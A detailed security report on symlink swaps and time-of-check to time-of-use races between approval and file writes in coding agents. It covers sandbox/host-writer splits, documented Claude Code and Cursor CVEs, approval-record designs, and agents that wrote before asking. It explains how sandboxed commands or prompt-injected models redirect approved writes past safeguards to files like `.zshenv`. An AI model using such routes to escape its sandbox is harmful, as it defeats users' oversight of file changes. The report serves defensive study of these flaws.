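# Symlink swaps between approval and file write in coding agents

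## How a coding agent gets from a proposed edit to a changed file

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model work on a software project. The model requests file reads, edits, and commands such as builds and tests, and the program carries them out on the user's computer. Examples include Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and the agent in the Zed editor. Because models make mistakes and hostile text in a file or web page can steer them, most agents check a proposed edit before writing it to disk. The program examines the file's path to decide whether the agent may write there, and often asks the user for approval. If the edit is allowed, the program then writes the file.

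The check applies to a path, which can lead to a different file by the time the agent writes. A symbolic link, or symlink, is a directory entry that holds another path, which the operating system follows when a program opens the link. If another process replaces part of an approved path with a symlink before the agent writes, the agent writes to a file that nobody approved. Unix programmers have known about this kind of flaw for decades. Coding agents are a new setting for it. Between the check and the write, a person may be reading a prompt, and commands the agent started can rearrange the directories.

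### The stages of an edit

Suppose an agent's workspace, the directory tree in which it may work, is `/home/ana/shop`. The user wants a lower upload limit, and the model proposes a change to `config/limits.json`. The model cannot access the disk, so it produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool (here the one for editing files) and supplies its arguments (here a path and the new contents). Ordinary program code carries out every step after that.

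The call goes to the permission layer. In Claude Code, this layer checks the call against the user's deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code points out that the program enforces these rules, not the model. Instructions in the model's prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the program permits. Users can also install hooks, which are their own scripts that run before the permission prompt and can block the call, force the prompt or skip it. Deny rules still apply when a hook skips the prompt.

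If no rule determines whether an edit is allowed, the permission mode does. Manual mode shows the user the proposed edit and waits for an answer. The acceptEdits mode allows edits inside the working directories without asking, and in auto mode a classifier reviews the action in the user's place. Another mode skips the prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only for containers and virtual machines. An approval is therefore permission for a write, and it can come from a person at a prompt or from a standing rule. It can also outlast a single edit. A Claude Code user can approve file changes for the rest of the session, so one keystroke may cover a write that the agent makes an hour later. OpenAI describes a similar choice in Codex between approving an action once and approving that type of action.

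In the last step, the part of the agent that edits files opens the path and writes the new contents there. In many agents this part, called the host-side writer in this report, runs outside any sandbox with the user's full rights. When the writer opens the path, the operating system works out from the beginning which file the path leads to, regardless of the earlier check.

### What the operating system does with a path

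The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes how the kernel resolves a path. For `/home/ana/shop/config/limits.json`, the kernel starts at the root directory, because the path begins with a slash, and looks up `home` there. It then looks up `ana` in `home`, `shop` in `ana`, and so on. Each of these names is a component of the path. The lookup fails if the process lacks permission to search a directory, or if any component before the last is missing or does not resolve to a directory. The final component, `limits.json`, need not be a directory or even exist, since the program may be about to create it. The directories before it are its ancestors.

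If `config` is a symlink, the kernel first resolves the path stored in it, starting from `shop` if that path is relative and from the root if it is absolute. It then looks for `limits.json` in the directory it reaches. The stored path may itself contain further symlinks, and Linux returns an error after following 40 in one resolution. A program that simply opens the full path receives an open file, and nothing in the result shows that the kernel followed a symlink.

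When a symlink is the last component of a path, rather than an earlier one, the operation determines whether the kernel follows it. `lstat` describes the link itself, while `stat` describes the file it points to. Opening a path for writing follows the link unless the program asks the kernel to refuse, so the last component is fairly easy to guard. Claude Code's editing tools refuse a path that ends in a symlink and direct the model to the link's target, but Anthropic acknowledges that a write can still pass through an ancestor directory that is a symlink.

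The kernel resolves `..` to the parent of the directory it has reached after following any symlinks. If `config` links to `/srv/shared/settings`, then `config/../README.md` leads to `/srv/shared/README.md`. A program that simplifies the path as text, by deleting `config/..`, arrives at the README in the workspace instead. To avoid such errors, a program can compute the canonical path, which is the absolute path that remains after resolving every symlink and every `..`.

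*Permissions and sandboxing*, a UT Austin course deck, gives an example in which the agent may work in `/repo` and the requested path is `/repo/exports/latest`, a symlink to `/private/payroll`. A string comparison accepts the request because the path starts with `/repo`. The function on the slide resolves the path first and rejects it because the result is outside `/repo`. This is the right way to check a path, but the function returns a path that the caller still has to open.

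That remaining step matters because a path is an instruction for finding a file, and following it can lead to different files for different processes or at different times. A relative path starts from the working directory of the process that uses it, and a process may have its own root directory or its own private set of mounted filesystems. Any process that has write permission on `shop` can also rename `config` and put something else under the old name. Even a canonical path can later lead to a different file, because it records the result of one lookup and the system does a new lookup each time the path is used. A handle, the descriptor that a program receives when it opens a file, keeps referring to that same file.

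Claude Code's permission layer accounts for part of this. It checks both the path the model requested and the file that path resolves to. According to Anthropic, an allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. If the tool cannot determine where a path leads, for instance because its links form a loop, it refuses the operation. When a tool later opens the approved file, it also confirms that the path still resolves to the approved location, so the designers evidently expect that this may change after approval.

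### Time of check to time of use

This kind of problem is called time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. The American non-profit MITRE maintains a catalogue of software flaws called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Its entry *CWE-367* defines the weakness as a program checking the state of a resource before using it, when that state can change in between and make the check's result invalid. The resource may be a file, a region of memory or a variable that several threads share. The flaw matters to security only if someone other than the program can influence the resource between the check and the use.

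The classic Unix cases involve temporary files and privileged programs. Berkeley Unix gained symlinks in 1982, and every user could create entries in the shared directory `/tmp`. If a program chose a predictable file name there and checked that no such file existed, another user could create a link with that name just before the program created the file. The program could then end up writing through the link. The mail program of 4.3 BSD still had a temporary-file race in the early 1990s.

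The privileged case is closer to what happens in a coding agent. A setuid-root program runs with the administrator's rights, whoever starts it. In MITRE's example, such a program calls `access()` to check whether the person who started it may write to a file, then calls `fopen()` to open the file. Both functions take a file name, so if someone replaces the file with a symlink between the two calls, the program uses its root privileges on a file that the person who started it had no right to change. MITRE adds that the program doesn't have to run as root, because any program that can do something the attacker cannot is a possible target. A host-side writer with the user's full rights is such a program whenever another process on the machine has fewer rights.

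The old remedies only partly apply to coding agents. MITRE's most basic advice is not to perform a check before the use. A setuid program can nearly follow this advice by taking on the identity of the user who started it and opening the file, so that the operating system checks permissions at the moment of opening. A coding agent cannot rely on that check, because the user's account can usually change both `limits.json` and the user's shell startup file. Only the agent's permission layer distinguishes an edit the user approved from one the user never saw, and it has to do so before the write. The interval between check and use can also be much longer, since an agent may wait minutes while someone reads a proposed change, whereas in the setuid example the interval falls between two neighbouring system calls.

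### Swaps and planted links

CWE-367 and CWE-61 are easy to confuse. CWE-367 covers TOCTOU flaws, which concern timing and can affect any resource. CWE-61 covers programs that open a file without sufficiently allowing for the chance that it is a symlink to a target outside the intended area. MITRE notes that either kind of flaw can occur without the other. A separate entry, CWE-363 (*Race Condition Enabling Link Following*), covers cases where they occur together, in which a program checks a file or directory before accessing it and so leaves time for a link to replace it.

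MITRE classifies CWE-61 as a composite, a weakness that arises only when several others are present together. The required weaknesses include a race condition, predictable names and badly assigned permissions. In practice, though, people file flaws under CWE-61 whose descriptions contain no race. MITRE warns that it may change or deprecate such composites, and asks those who classify a flaw to look for the root cause. Because the CWE number on a vulnerability record doesn't reliably show whether the flaw involves a race, readers need the description to find out.

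For coding agents, the more useful distinction is between a planted link and a swap. A planted link is already in place when the permission layer checks the path. In a swap, a symlink replaces an ordinary file or directory on the path after the check and before the write.

Claude Code had a flaw of the planted kind before version 2.1.7. According to the vulnerability register GCVE (2026), a user could deny access to a file, but the agent could still read it through an existing symlink because the deny rule did not take effect. The flaw involved a read and did not depend on timing. A permission layer can catch a link like this one by resolving the path before applying its rules. Even a perfect implementation of this measure does not help against a swap, because the link does not exist yet when the check runs.

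### A sandboxed shell and an unsandboxed editor

A swap needs a second process that can change the workspace. The agent often supplies one, because many agents reach the user's files by two routes. Guidance from the University of Vermont describes these routes for Claude Code: the built-in file tools, which run inside the agent's own process, and shell commands, with all the child processes they start. Each route has its own controls, and a control on one does not automatically apply to the other.

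Coding agents can restrict shell commands with a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a running process can access. Claude Code uses Seatbelt for this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Its sandbox is off by default and, according to Anthropic, covers only shell commands; the Read, Edit and Write tools run outside it and follow the permission rules. Zed's sandbox applies to the terminal and fetch tools, according to its documentation, and Zed warns elsewhere that the sandbox gives no protection when the agent uses its edit tool. Cursor runs the agent's terminal commands in a restricted environment by default.

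The division exists because an edit call includes the file path, which a permission layer can check, while a shell command may not. For example, `npm test` does not show which files the test scripts will open. Anthropic acknowledges that its file rules do not apply to a Python or Node script that opens files itself. Restricting commands therefore requires a limit on the running process.

The host-side editor and sandboxed commands have to share a workspace. A build reads the source that the editor has just changed and writes its output nearby. Git replaces files when it switches branches, and package managers routinely create symlinks inside a project. Claude Code therefore lets sandboxed commands write to the working directory and everything below it by default. A sandboxed process can rename a directory there and leave a symlink under the old name. The link is only stored text and gives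 the process no new access, because the sandbox still blocks it from writing through the link to a forbidden place, but the sandbox does not restrict the host-side editor.

*CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that combined the two routes. Before version 2.1.64, Claude Code's sandbox did not stop sandboxed processes from creating symlinks to locations outside the workspace. When the agent later wrote to a path that ran through such a link, its unsandboxed process followed the link and wrote outside the workspace without asking the user. Neither the command nor the editor could have written there alone. Reliable exploitation required prompt injection, in which untrusted text in the model's context leads the model to run the command. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 7.7 (high).

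The record is labelled CWE-61 (symlink following) and CWE-22 (path traversal) but not CWE-367 (time-of-check to time-of-use race), and its description doesn't mention a race. The flaw is therefore better evidence for the danger of having two sets of permissions over one workspace than for the danger of swaps in particular. But the same arrangement makes a swap possible. Anthropic notes that in the sandbox's auto-allow mode, commands that change files within the sandbox's limits run without a prompt even in Manual mode, where the editing tools would ask. A user who approves every edit by hand may therefore never see the command that changes a directory in the file's path, and a process that an earlier command left running can make that change while the prompt is still on the screen.

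## How a swapped path redirects an approved write

Suppose the model proposes replacing the text of `build/report.txt` in the workspace `/home/ana/shop`. The user, Ana, works in Manual mode, so the agent needs her approval before writing. A build script that the agent started a few minutes earlier is still running. The times below are illustrative, and the only file damaged is an old report.

| Illustrative time | Event | Where `build/report.txt` leads |
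|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | The permission layer resolves the path and finds an ordinary file in the workspace. | `/home/ana/shop/build/report.txt` |
| 10:00:00.1 | The agent shows Ana the path and the new text. | `/home/ana/shop/build/report.txt` |
| 10:01:30.0 | The build script renames `build` to `build-old` and creates a symlink called `build` that holds `/home/ana/archive`. | `/home/ana/archive/report.txt` |
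| 10:02:10.0 | Ana approves the edit. | `/home/ana/archive/report.txt` |
| 10:02:10.1 | The host-side writer opens the path and writes the new text. | `/home/ana/archive/report.txt` |

The path on Ana's screen hasn't changed, but when the writer opens it, the kernel follows the link at `build` to `/home/ana/archive`. The writer then replaces the text of `report.txt` in that directory, or creates the file if it doesn't exist. The file Ana meant to change remains in `build-old` with its old text. This can happen without an attacker, since a build tool may replace its output directory with a link for ordinary reasons.

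*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines TOCTOU flaws for agents that operate web pages. Bind(a, s) is the concrete target of an action a when the environment is in state s. A vulnerability occurs when the state changes between check and use so that Bind(a, s_check) ≠ Bind(a, s_use).

For a coding agent, the action is "write to `build/report.txt`" and the target is a file. While Ana reads, a build can change hundreds of other files without affecting her approval. The problem arises only if the path comes to lead to a different file, so a defence has to compare the target at approval with the target at the time of the write. Checking for any change in the workspace would raise constant false alarms.

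### The approval gap and the write gap

The approval gap runs from the permission check until the agent starts to carry out the approved edit. It lasts 130 seconds in the example and could last hours if Ana were away. The write gap runs from the last check of the path to the system call that opens the file for writing. After that call the writer uses a handle, so changes to the path don't affect which file it writes to. If the agent checks the path again after the approval, the write gap is usually far shorter than the approval gap. Otherwise the permission check is the last check, and the write gap includes the whole wait for approval.

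The length of the approval gap depends on how the edit is approved. In Manual mode, it lasts as long as the person takes to answer. Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan from Claude Code version 2.1.283. In that mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code approves most edits in the working directory without asking the user or the classifier, so only its own processing time separates the check from the write. When the classifier does review an action, the gap also includes a round trip to a model. Automatic approval therefore leaves less time for a swap, but it also removes the person who might have questioned the edit.

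Re-checking the path just before the write can catch a swap made during the approval gap. In the example, a re-check at 10:02:10.05 would find that `build` now leads to the archive. It would miss a swap made a few hundredths of a second later, in the write gap. Jiang and colleagues tested a similar defence in browser agents, validating the page immediately before each action. This cut the window from the seconds an agent spends planning to roughly a hundred milliseconds. That figure doesn't apply to files, where the delays are different, but a file re-check also leaves some time between the validation and the action.

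Writing through a handle addresses the write gap, because the program can check the object it has opened and then write to that same object. If the program opens the handle before the prompt and keeps it open, the handle can cover the approval gap as well. Isolating the agent's file access limits where a redirected write can land, but it does not prevent the path from changing during either gap.

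Shortening the gap between approval and write helps more against accidents than against attackers. Suppose a build tool replaces `build` at random moments, once an hour on average. The chance of at least one replacement in t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/3600), which is about 3.5% for a gap of 130 seconds and about 0.003% for a tenth of a second. The second figure is a poor guide to the risk of a deliberate attack, because a hostile process does not act at random moments and may get another chance with every edit.

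### Where a path can change

The most obvious place to swap in a link is the final component of the path. A link that replaces `report.txt` itself can hold any path, so the write can reach a file with a different name. A program can have the kernel refuse such a link, or it can write a temporary file next to the target and rename it into place, which replaces a link at the final name instead of following it. Jiang and colleagues also mention hard links, which are additional directory entries for an existing file. Refusing to follow symlinks doesn't stop a write through a hard link.

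Neither the refusal nor the rename protects the directories above the file. A symlink at `build` redirects every write below that directory. The last name in the path stays the same, so the link by itself can send Ana's text only to something called `report.txt`, in whatever directory the link points to. A process can also redirect the write without a symlink, by renaming `build` and giving its name to another directory. The write then reaches a different file, which may still be inside the workspace. A re-check therefore needs to compare the resulting file with the approved one. A check that only confirms the path still leads into the workspace would accept a redirect to a sensitive file there.

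A relative path is also vulnerable because it depends on the working directory. If the agent checks `build/report.txt` from `/home/ana/shop` and then moves to a subproject before writing, the same path leads to a different file, even though no process has changed the directories. The paths can also diverge when the agent stays in the same directory, because a running process keeps a reference to the directory itself, not to its name. If another process renames `shop` and puts a new directory in its place, the agent's relative path still leads into the old directory, while the absolute path on the screen leads into the new one. Jiang and colleagues describe the usual remedy as resolving paths from a trusted anchor rather than from ambient process state. For an agent, this means fixing the starting directory at approval and using it for the write.

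Finally, the file may not exist yet. If the model tries to create `build/2026/report.txt` before the first build, the permission layer can resolve the path only as far as `/home/ana/shop` and has to treat the remaining names as text. Another process can then create `build` or `2026` as a link without replacing anything. Build directories are especially exposed because a clean build deletes and recreates them. When only the last name is missing, the program can use a kernel call that creates the file but fails if the name already exists. This checks the name and creates the file in one operation, but it doesn't check whether the directories above the file have been swapped.

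### What an attacker needs

To redirect a write deliberately, an attacker needs a process that can change directory entries in the workspace while the agent works. A sandboxed command can normally do this, even an ordinary one such as a test script or a dependency's installation step. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists malicious dependencies and compromised build scripts among the threats the sandbox should contain. Such code can run without the attacker manipulating the model, because a user who asks for the tests to pass has in effect asked for the project's test code to run.

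To swap the path, the process must also be running while an edit is pending. Development servers and file watchers routinely run during edits, and background test runs may too. If every command ends before the agent starts its next edit, a hostile command can only plant a link in advance.

The attacker also needs the agent to write through the changed entry. Many projects have files that agents update regularly, such as changelogs and generated reports, so the path may be easy to predict. Text injected into the model's context can make a particular write more likely and influence its contents. The attack is more likely to work with a tool that writes the whole file, because a tool that replaces one passage has to find that passage in the file it opens and will usually fail on an unrelated file.

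A swap helps an attacker only if the process making it has fewer rights than the host-side writer. Anthropic warns that without the sandbox, a Bash command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. A hostile dependency run by such a command can therefore write to its target directly, without a swap. Running without a sandbox is common. NCC Group, a security consultancy, notes that some coding agents do not enable sandboxing by default and that implementations differ between operating systems. Even with the sandbox switched on, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox cannot start, unless an administrator or user has changed that setting.

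### The confused deputy

When the process does have fewer rights, this is a confused deputy problem, in which someone with fewer rights induces a program to misuse its own. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the idea with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had special permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

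Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and its own special permission. It was supposed to use the user's authority for the debugging output, but had no way to specify this to the operating system. Hardy rejected having the compiler check the file name, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call for selecting one of the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's own solution was a capability, which both identifies a file and authorizes access to it, much as a Unix file handle does.

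A host-side writer is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the user's rights over the whole home directory but approval for only one edit. When it opens `build/report.txt`, the kernel checks the user's rights but not the approval. If the sandboxed process has put a link in that path, which it may do freely, the writer uses the user's rights to reach the link's target. In the Tymshare case, the user had to name the billing file, so a sufficiently complete list of forbidden names would have stopped the request. In a swap, the requested name stays harmless, so a name check that runs before the swap passes.

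CVE-2026-39861, the Claude Code flaw described in the previous section and fixed in version 2.1.64, is a documented case of this division of labour. Neither the sandboxed command nor Claude Code's own process could write outside the workspace by itself, but together they could write to arbitrary locations, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026).

The severity of the flaw is open to interpretation. GitHub's score of 7.7 uses version 4.0 of the CVSS scoring standard. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, also has the maximum score of 10.0 under version 3.1. The 10.0 is for an attack that needs no user interaction and has effects beyond the vulnerable component. The 7.7 is for an attack that needs certain conditions and a user's passive involvement, which fits the advisory's remark about prompt injection better. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-39861*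 (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none" and the technical impact as "total". CISA made that assessment on the day the record appeared, so it doesn't show whether the flaw was exploited later.

### What a redirected write can do

The advisory says the combined write could lead to code execution. Whether it does depends on which program later reads the target file and what text the agent wrote to it.

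Code can run if a program outside the sandbox treats the file as instructions. Anthropic warns against allowing writes to shell startup files, system configuration directories, and the directories in which the shell looks for executables. Claude Code also has a longer list of protected paths, to which most modes do not allow writes automatically. Besides shell startup files such as `.bashrc` and `.zshrc`, the list includes:

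- `.git` and `.husky`, which can contain hooks, scripts that Git runs at events such as a commit
- `.vscode` and `.idea`, which hold editor settings
- package-manager files such as `.npmrc`, which can change where packages come from, and `.pnp.cjs`, which contains JavaScript that Yarn uses to load them
- `.mcp.json`, which lists external tool servers for the agent to use

These files carry different levels of risk. A shell runs its startup file as soon as the user opens a new terminal, whereas Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for servers in a project's `.mcp.json`. A Git hook runs only when its event occurs, and Git ignores it if the file is not executable.

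Protection for these paths depends on the agent recognizing them. In Manual and acceptEdits modes, Claude Code asks the user before writing to one, while auto mode sends the write to the classifier and dontAsk mode denies it. If `build/report.txt` leads to an ordinary file during the check and to a protected one during the write, none of these measures applies unless the agent checks the path again. A redirect can matter even within the project. When the working directory is a linked Git worktree, an additional working copy that shares a repository, the sandbox lets commands write to the shared `.git` directory but not to its hooks or configuration. A sandboxed process would need the writer's permissions to change a hook there.

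To run commands, the attacker also needs text that works as instructions. If Ana's report replaced her `.bashrc`, her next terminal would probably show error messages and lose her usual settings. If the approved text contained shell commands, perhaps in installation notes, the shell could run them, even if Ana had read every line and rightly approved it for a document. An attacker who can steer the model through injected text has more control over what gets written than one who can only alter directories.

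A later Claude Code flaw, involving how the program handled worktrees together with symlinks and a Git monitoring feature, illustrates the more serious outcome. According to GitLab, an attacker could overwrite files in the user's home directory, such as `.zshenv`, and so run code outside the macOS sandbox. The zsh shell reads `.zshenv` whenever it starts, even for a script, so the user need not open that file or run anything suspicious. Reliable exploitation required the user to clone a malicious repository and run Claude Code on it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) lists versions from 2.1.38 up to, but not including, 2.1.163 as affected.

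If no program executes the target, the result is a damaged or unwanted file. Tymshare's billing file and the old report in Ana's archive are both examples. The damage can be hard to notice because the agent's write finishes without an error. Anthropic recommends acceptEdits mode to users who prefer to review changes afterwards in their editor or with `git diff`. But `git diff` compares files in the repository, so it would not show the overwritten report in `/home/ana/archive`, and Ana could not restore the report from the project's Git history.

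## What an approval covers: the name, the file or the contents

Ana approved an edit to `build/report.txt`, and the agent opened that same path when it overwrote the report in her archive. If the agent records only the path text when she approves the edit, it cannot detect that the path now leads to a different file. It could instead record the canonical path, the file's identity, or a hash of its contents, then check that value again just before writing and stop if it has changed. This would still miss a swap made between the final check and the write.

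### Four ways to record an approval

The path text is the string in the model's tool call. Comparing it again detects only a request for a different path, such as when the model gets approval for `build/report.txt` and then asks to write `build/summary.txt`. It doesn't detect a symlink swap, because the swap doesn't change the string.

The canonical path in Ana's case was `/home/ana/shop/build/report.txt` at the check and `/home/ana/archive/report.txt` at the write, so comparing the two would have stopped the edit. This comparison detects a new symlink at any component of the path, but not an ordinary directory that replaces `build` or a hard link that replaces `report.txt`, because those leave the canonical path unchanged.

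Some projects contain links that are supposed to change. Suppose `current` links to `releases/41`, and while Ana reads a proposed edit to `current/config.json`, a deployment script points `current` at `releases/42`. Ana then approves the edit. An agent that resolves the requested path again will notice the change and stop. It could instead open the canonical path, which leads to the file in release 41 that Ana saw. That path needs a check too. A canonical path resolves to itself, so if it later resolves to anything else, a link has appeared somewhere along it.

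On Unix, an inode number identifies a file within its filesystem, and a device number identifies the filesystem. Ana's two reports have different pairs of numbers, so comparing both numbers detects a redirect whether it comes from a symlink, a replaced directory or a changed working directory. The comparison misses an edit made in place, which changes neither number. It also accepts a file that another process has moved elsewhere on the same filesystem and linked to from the old name, although the file may now have a different role. A match after a long wait is not conclusive, because a filesystem can give a deleted file's inode number to a new file. An agent can prevent this reuse by keeping the original file open. The comparison is most useful when the agent reads the numbers from the handle it is about to write through.

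Checking a file's identity also produces false alarms. Many editors save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. If Ana fixes a typo in the report while the approval prompt is open, the report may get a new inode number, and the agent will treat it as a different file from the one it asked her to approve.

A hash is a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and it changes if any byte changes. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) describes a record of this kind as the pair (p, H(R[p])), where p is a path, R[p] is the content at that path in repository R, and H is the SHA-256 hash function. Before execution, a checker computes H(R′[p]) for the current repository R′ and accepts if the hashes match. When the agent proposes an edit, the prompt shows a change from old text to new. If a colleague alters the old text after Ana reads the prompt, the agent will no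 longer make the change she read, and the hash can detect this while the other records can't.

A hash does not fully protect against redirection, because any file with the same contents will match. All empty files have the same hash, and tools generate identical configuration files in many projects. A hostile process may also be able to arrange a match.

Claude Code requires the model to view a file before editing it, a check that resembles a content record. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.159 to v2.1.160 Major Updates* (2026), version 2.1.160 relaxed this requirement so that viewing a single file with `grep` is enough. The check helps prevent edits based on guesswork, but it only covers whether the model has viewed the file, while an approval record has to identify the exact text the user saw.

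The table compares the four records, assuming that the agent also notes when a file did not exist.

| Change after approval | Path text | Canonical path | Device and inode | Hash of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A symlink replaces the file or an ancestor and leads to another file | Misses | Detects | Detects | Detects if the contents differ |
| Another ordinary directory takes an ancestor's name | Misses | Misses | Detects | Detects if the contents differ |
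| A hard link to another file takes the file's name | Misses | Misses | Detects | Detects if the contents differ |
| A program edits the file in place | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| A program saves the file by replacing it | Misses | Misses | Detects | Detects if the contents changed |
| A symlink appears at a name that did not exist | Misses | Detects | Detects if the link leads to an existing file | Detects if the link leads to an existing file |

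An agent needs both the canonical path and the file's identity to check that a write will go to the right place. It needs the hash for a separate check, whether the approved change still fits the text.

### Files that do not exist yet

A new file has no inode number and no contents to hash. The agent can instead record that the file is absent, along with the identity of the deepest existing directory and the remaining names in the path. In the earlier example of `build/2026/report.txt`, that directory is `/home/ana/shop`. If the build then creates `build` as an ordinary directory, the canonical path is unchanged and the edit can go ahead, as it should. If `build` appears as a symlink, resolving the path again gives a different result.

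Path resolution can fail, leaving the agent with no canonical path to record or show. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, the agent in Cursor before version 3.0 resolved a target path to confirm that it was inside the workspace. If resolution failed, for example because the target did not exist, the agent used the requested path and wrote without asking. Agents routinely create new files, so a fallback for missing targets runs during normal operation.

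### What the prompt has to show

The prompt has to show the canonical path, because a precise record of that path is little use if the user approved something else. Suppose the link to the archive is already in place when Ana sees the prompt, and the prompt shows only `build/report.txt`. The agent can record the archive path, compare it, find no change and write there without an error. Only Ana could have recognised the archive as the wrong place, and the prompt did not mention it. Showing the requested path next to the canonical one also helps, because a difference between them is a warning.

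If a path requested in Claude Code is inside the working directories but resolves to a file outside them, Anthropic says that acceptEdits mode does not approve the write automatically. Auto mode asks the user rather than the classifier to decide, unless an allow rule covers the write, and the prompt names the resolved path. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic added a setting that makes the file-editing tools refuse paths outside the working directories in every mode, so users who turn it on don't have to rely on noticing an odd path. The same release stopped users from approving a previously blocked call that they cannot read in full, for instance because the terminal is too short. A long resolved path with its middle cut out would raise the same concern.

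Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, treats the approval prompt as a security mechanism and sets out four conditions for it:

- A trusted component, separate from the agent, produces the description from the actual action.
- The description includes the facts relevant to security, such as a write outside the workspace.
- The agent cannot draw over the prompt or answer it.
- Only the action that the user approved can run under that approval.

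Weng borrows the idea from digital signatures and hardware wallets, where a trusted display shows what the user is about to sign. Weng's prototype implements the analysis of actions and the link between approval and execution, but assumes that the agent cannot bypass it. Shell commands are hard to describe accurately. The prototype marked 87% of 28,798 examples of normal command use as impossible to inspect, and each of those would need a prompt. File edits are easier to describe because the program can usually compute the canonical path and show it.

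### Writing first and asking afterwards

All of this assumes that the agent waits for the user's answer. *GhostApproval*, a July 2026 disclosure by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that Amazon Q Developer wrote an edit to disk before offering an Undo option, and that Windsurf wrote before showing its Accept and Reject buttons. Neither write had an approval before it, so there was no gap between approval and write. By the time the user clicks Reject, a shell may have read the new startup file, or a file watcher may have rebuilt the project from the new source.

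Undo also writes to a path. If a symlink appears at that path after the agent writes the edit but before Ana rejects it, an agent that restores the old text by path name puts it in the wrong file and leaves the unwanted edit in place.

An agent can run a command before approval if it keeps the results isolated. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a design in which a language model receives the command and a report of its effects, then allows or blocks it. If the model allows the command, the system keeps the resulting state and returns the output to the agent. If the model blocks it, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to choose a safer alternative. The decision can therefore take into account effects that the command's text may not reveal. But running the command first is safe only if no program outside the trial run can act on the results before the decision.

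### Standing approvals

A standing approval separates Ana's decision from the agent's check. Suppose that at ten in the morning she allows edits for the rest of the session, and the agent edits `build/report.txt` at three in the afternoon. The agent checks the path perhaps a few milliseconds before the write, but Ana made her decision five hours earlier. Any changes that builds and scripts made to the directories in those five hours came after her decision.

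In Claude Code, approval of file changes ends with the session. When a user approves a shell command with "don't ask again", Anthropic says the program saves a rule in the project's local settings, normally at the root of the Git repository, and applies it to later sessions anywhere in that repository. Claude Code offers this longer approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow.

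A long gap between approval and write makes timing unimportant. A link that replaces `build` at noon is a swap relative to Ana's approval, but it is already planted by the check at three, so an agent that resolves the path at every check can catch it. Whether it does depends on how broad the allow rule is. Claude Code also matches allow rules against the resolved file, so a rule for one literal path does not cover the archive, but a rule for everything under `docs` covers a redirect from one file in `docs` to another.

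The more precise records work poorly for standing approvals. A hash of the contents stops matching after the agent's own first edit, and so does the file's identity if the agent saves by replacing the file. The agent could update its record after each of its own writes, so that only changes by other programs would trigger a new prompt. But Ana would then get a prompt each time she had edited the file herself, even though she chose the standing approval to avoid prompts.

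Hossen measured a similar trade-off for approvals of deployments and commands, where the run reads many files besides the approved one. The study covers 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories, and 542 of them changed a file that the approved run was configured to read. In 296 of those 542 commits (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same, so a hash of that file would have missed the change. Hashing every file the run reads would have caught them all, but it would have required a new approval request on about one commit in ten. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. All 20 repositories were found by searching for files that delegate to others, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere. None of these commits involved an attacker, and the problem is common in projects of this kind.

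The allow rules in the two coding agents that Hossen studied, one of which is Claude Code, match the text of a command and are not tied to the contents of any file. Cursor had the same weakness in its handling of tool servers before version 1.3. It tied approval of a tool server to its configuration entry and accepted later changes to the entry's content without a new prompt. Hossen also mentions an agent that, after a time-of-check to time-of-use advisory, refuses some commands unless the approval is tied to exactly one local script.

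An edit names a single file, so it needs no such list. But the directories above the file also determine where the write goes, and a record of the path text doesn't show which directories those names resolve to.

Who makes the record also matters. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to list and hash the files behind an approval. The hash was correct in 61 of 62 records, but the choice of files varied. Sixteen runs on one deployment produced five different lists, and in two of those runs the list left out every file that defined the infrastructure. Hossen concludes that the checking program should compute the hash itself and take the list from a source it can verify. For file edits, the agent's ordinary code, not the model, should therefore resolve the path and record the result.

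### Rules that judged the link's name

Deny rules need the same care as prompts. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.120 did not account for symlinks when checking deny rules. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59829 Detail* (2025), if a user had denied access to a file and the agent could reach a symlink pointing to it, the agent could access the file through the link. The permission layer compared the link's name in the request with the target's name in the rule.

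The same kind of flaw came back as CVE-2026-25724, the planted-link example mentioned earlier, which was fixed in version 2.1.7. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes it in nearly the same words, with `/etc/passwd` as the example of a denied file. Neither record explains why a second fix was necessary. Both flaws involved planted links rather than races, and the reported harm was access to a denied file, not a redirected write.

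CVE-2025-59829 has a severity score of 2.3 (low) under CVSS 4.0, and CVE-2026-25724 has 7.5 (high) under CVSS 3.1, although their descriptions differ much less. The lower score is based on passive user involvement and a limited loss of confidentiality, and the higher one on no user involvement and a serious loss.

Resolving the requested path would have caught both flaws, but the path in the rule may contain a link, so it has to be resolved too. On macOS, for example, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.268, a deny rule whose path included such a link did not apply when the agent requested the file by its real path.

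### The 2026 dispute over planted links

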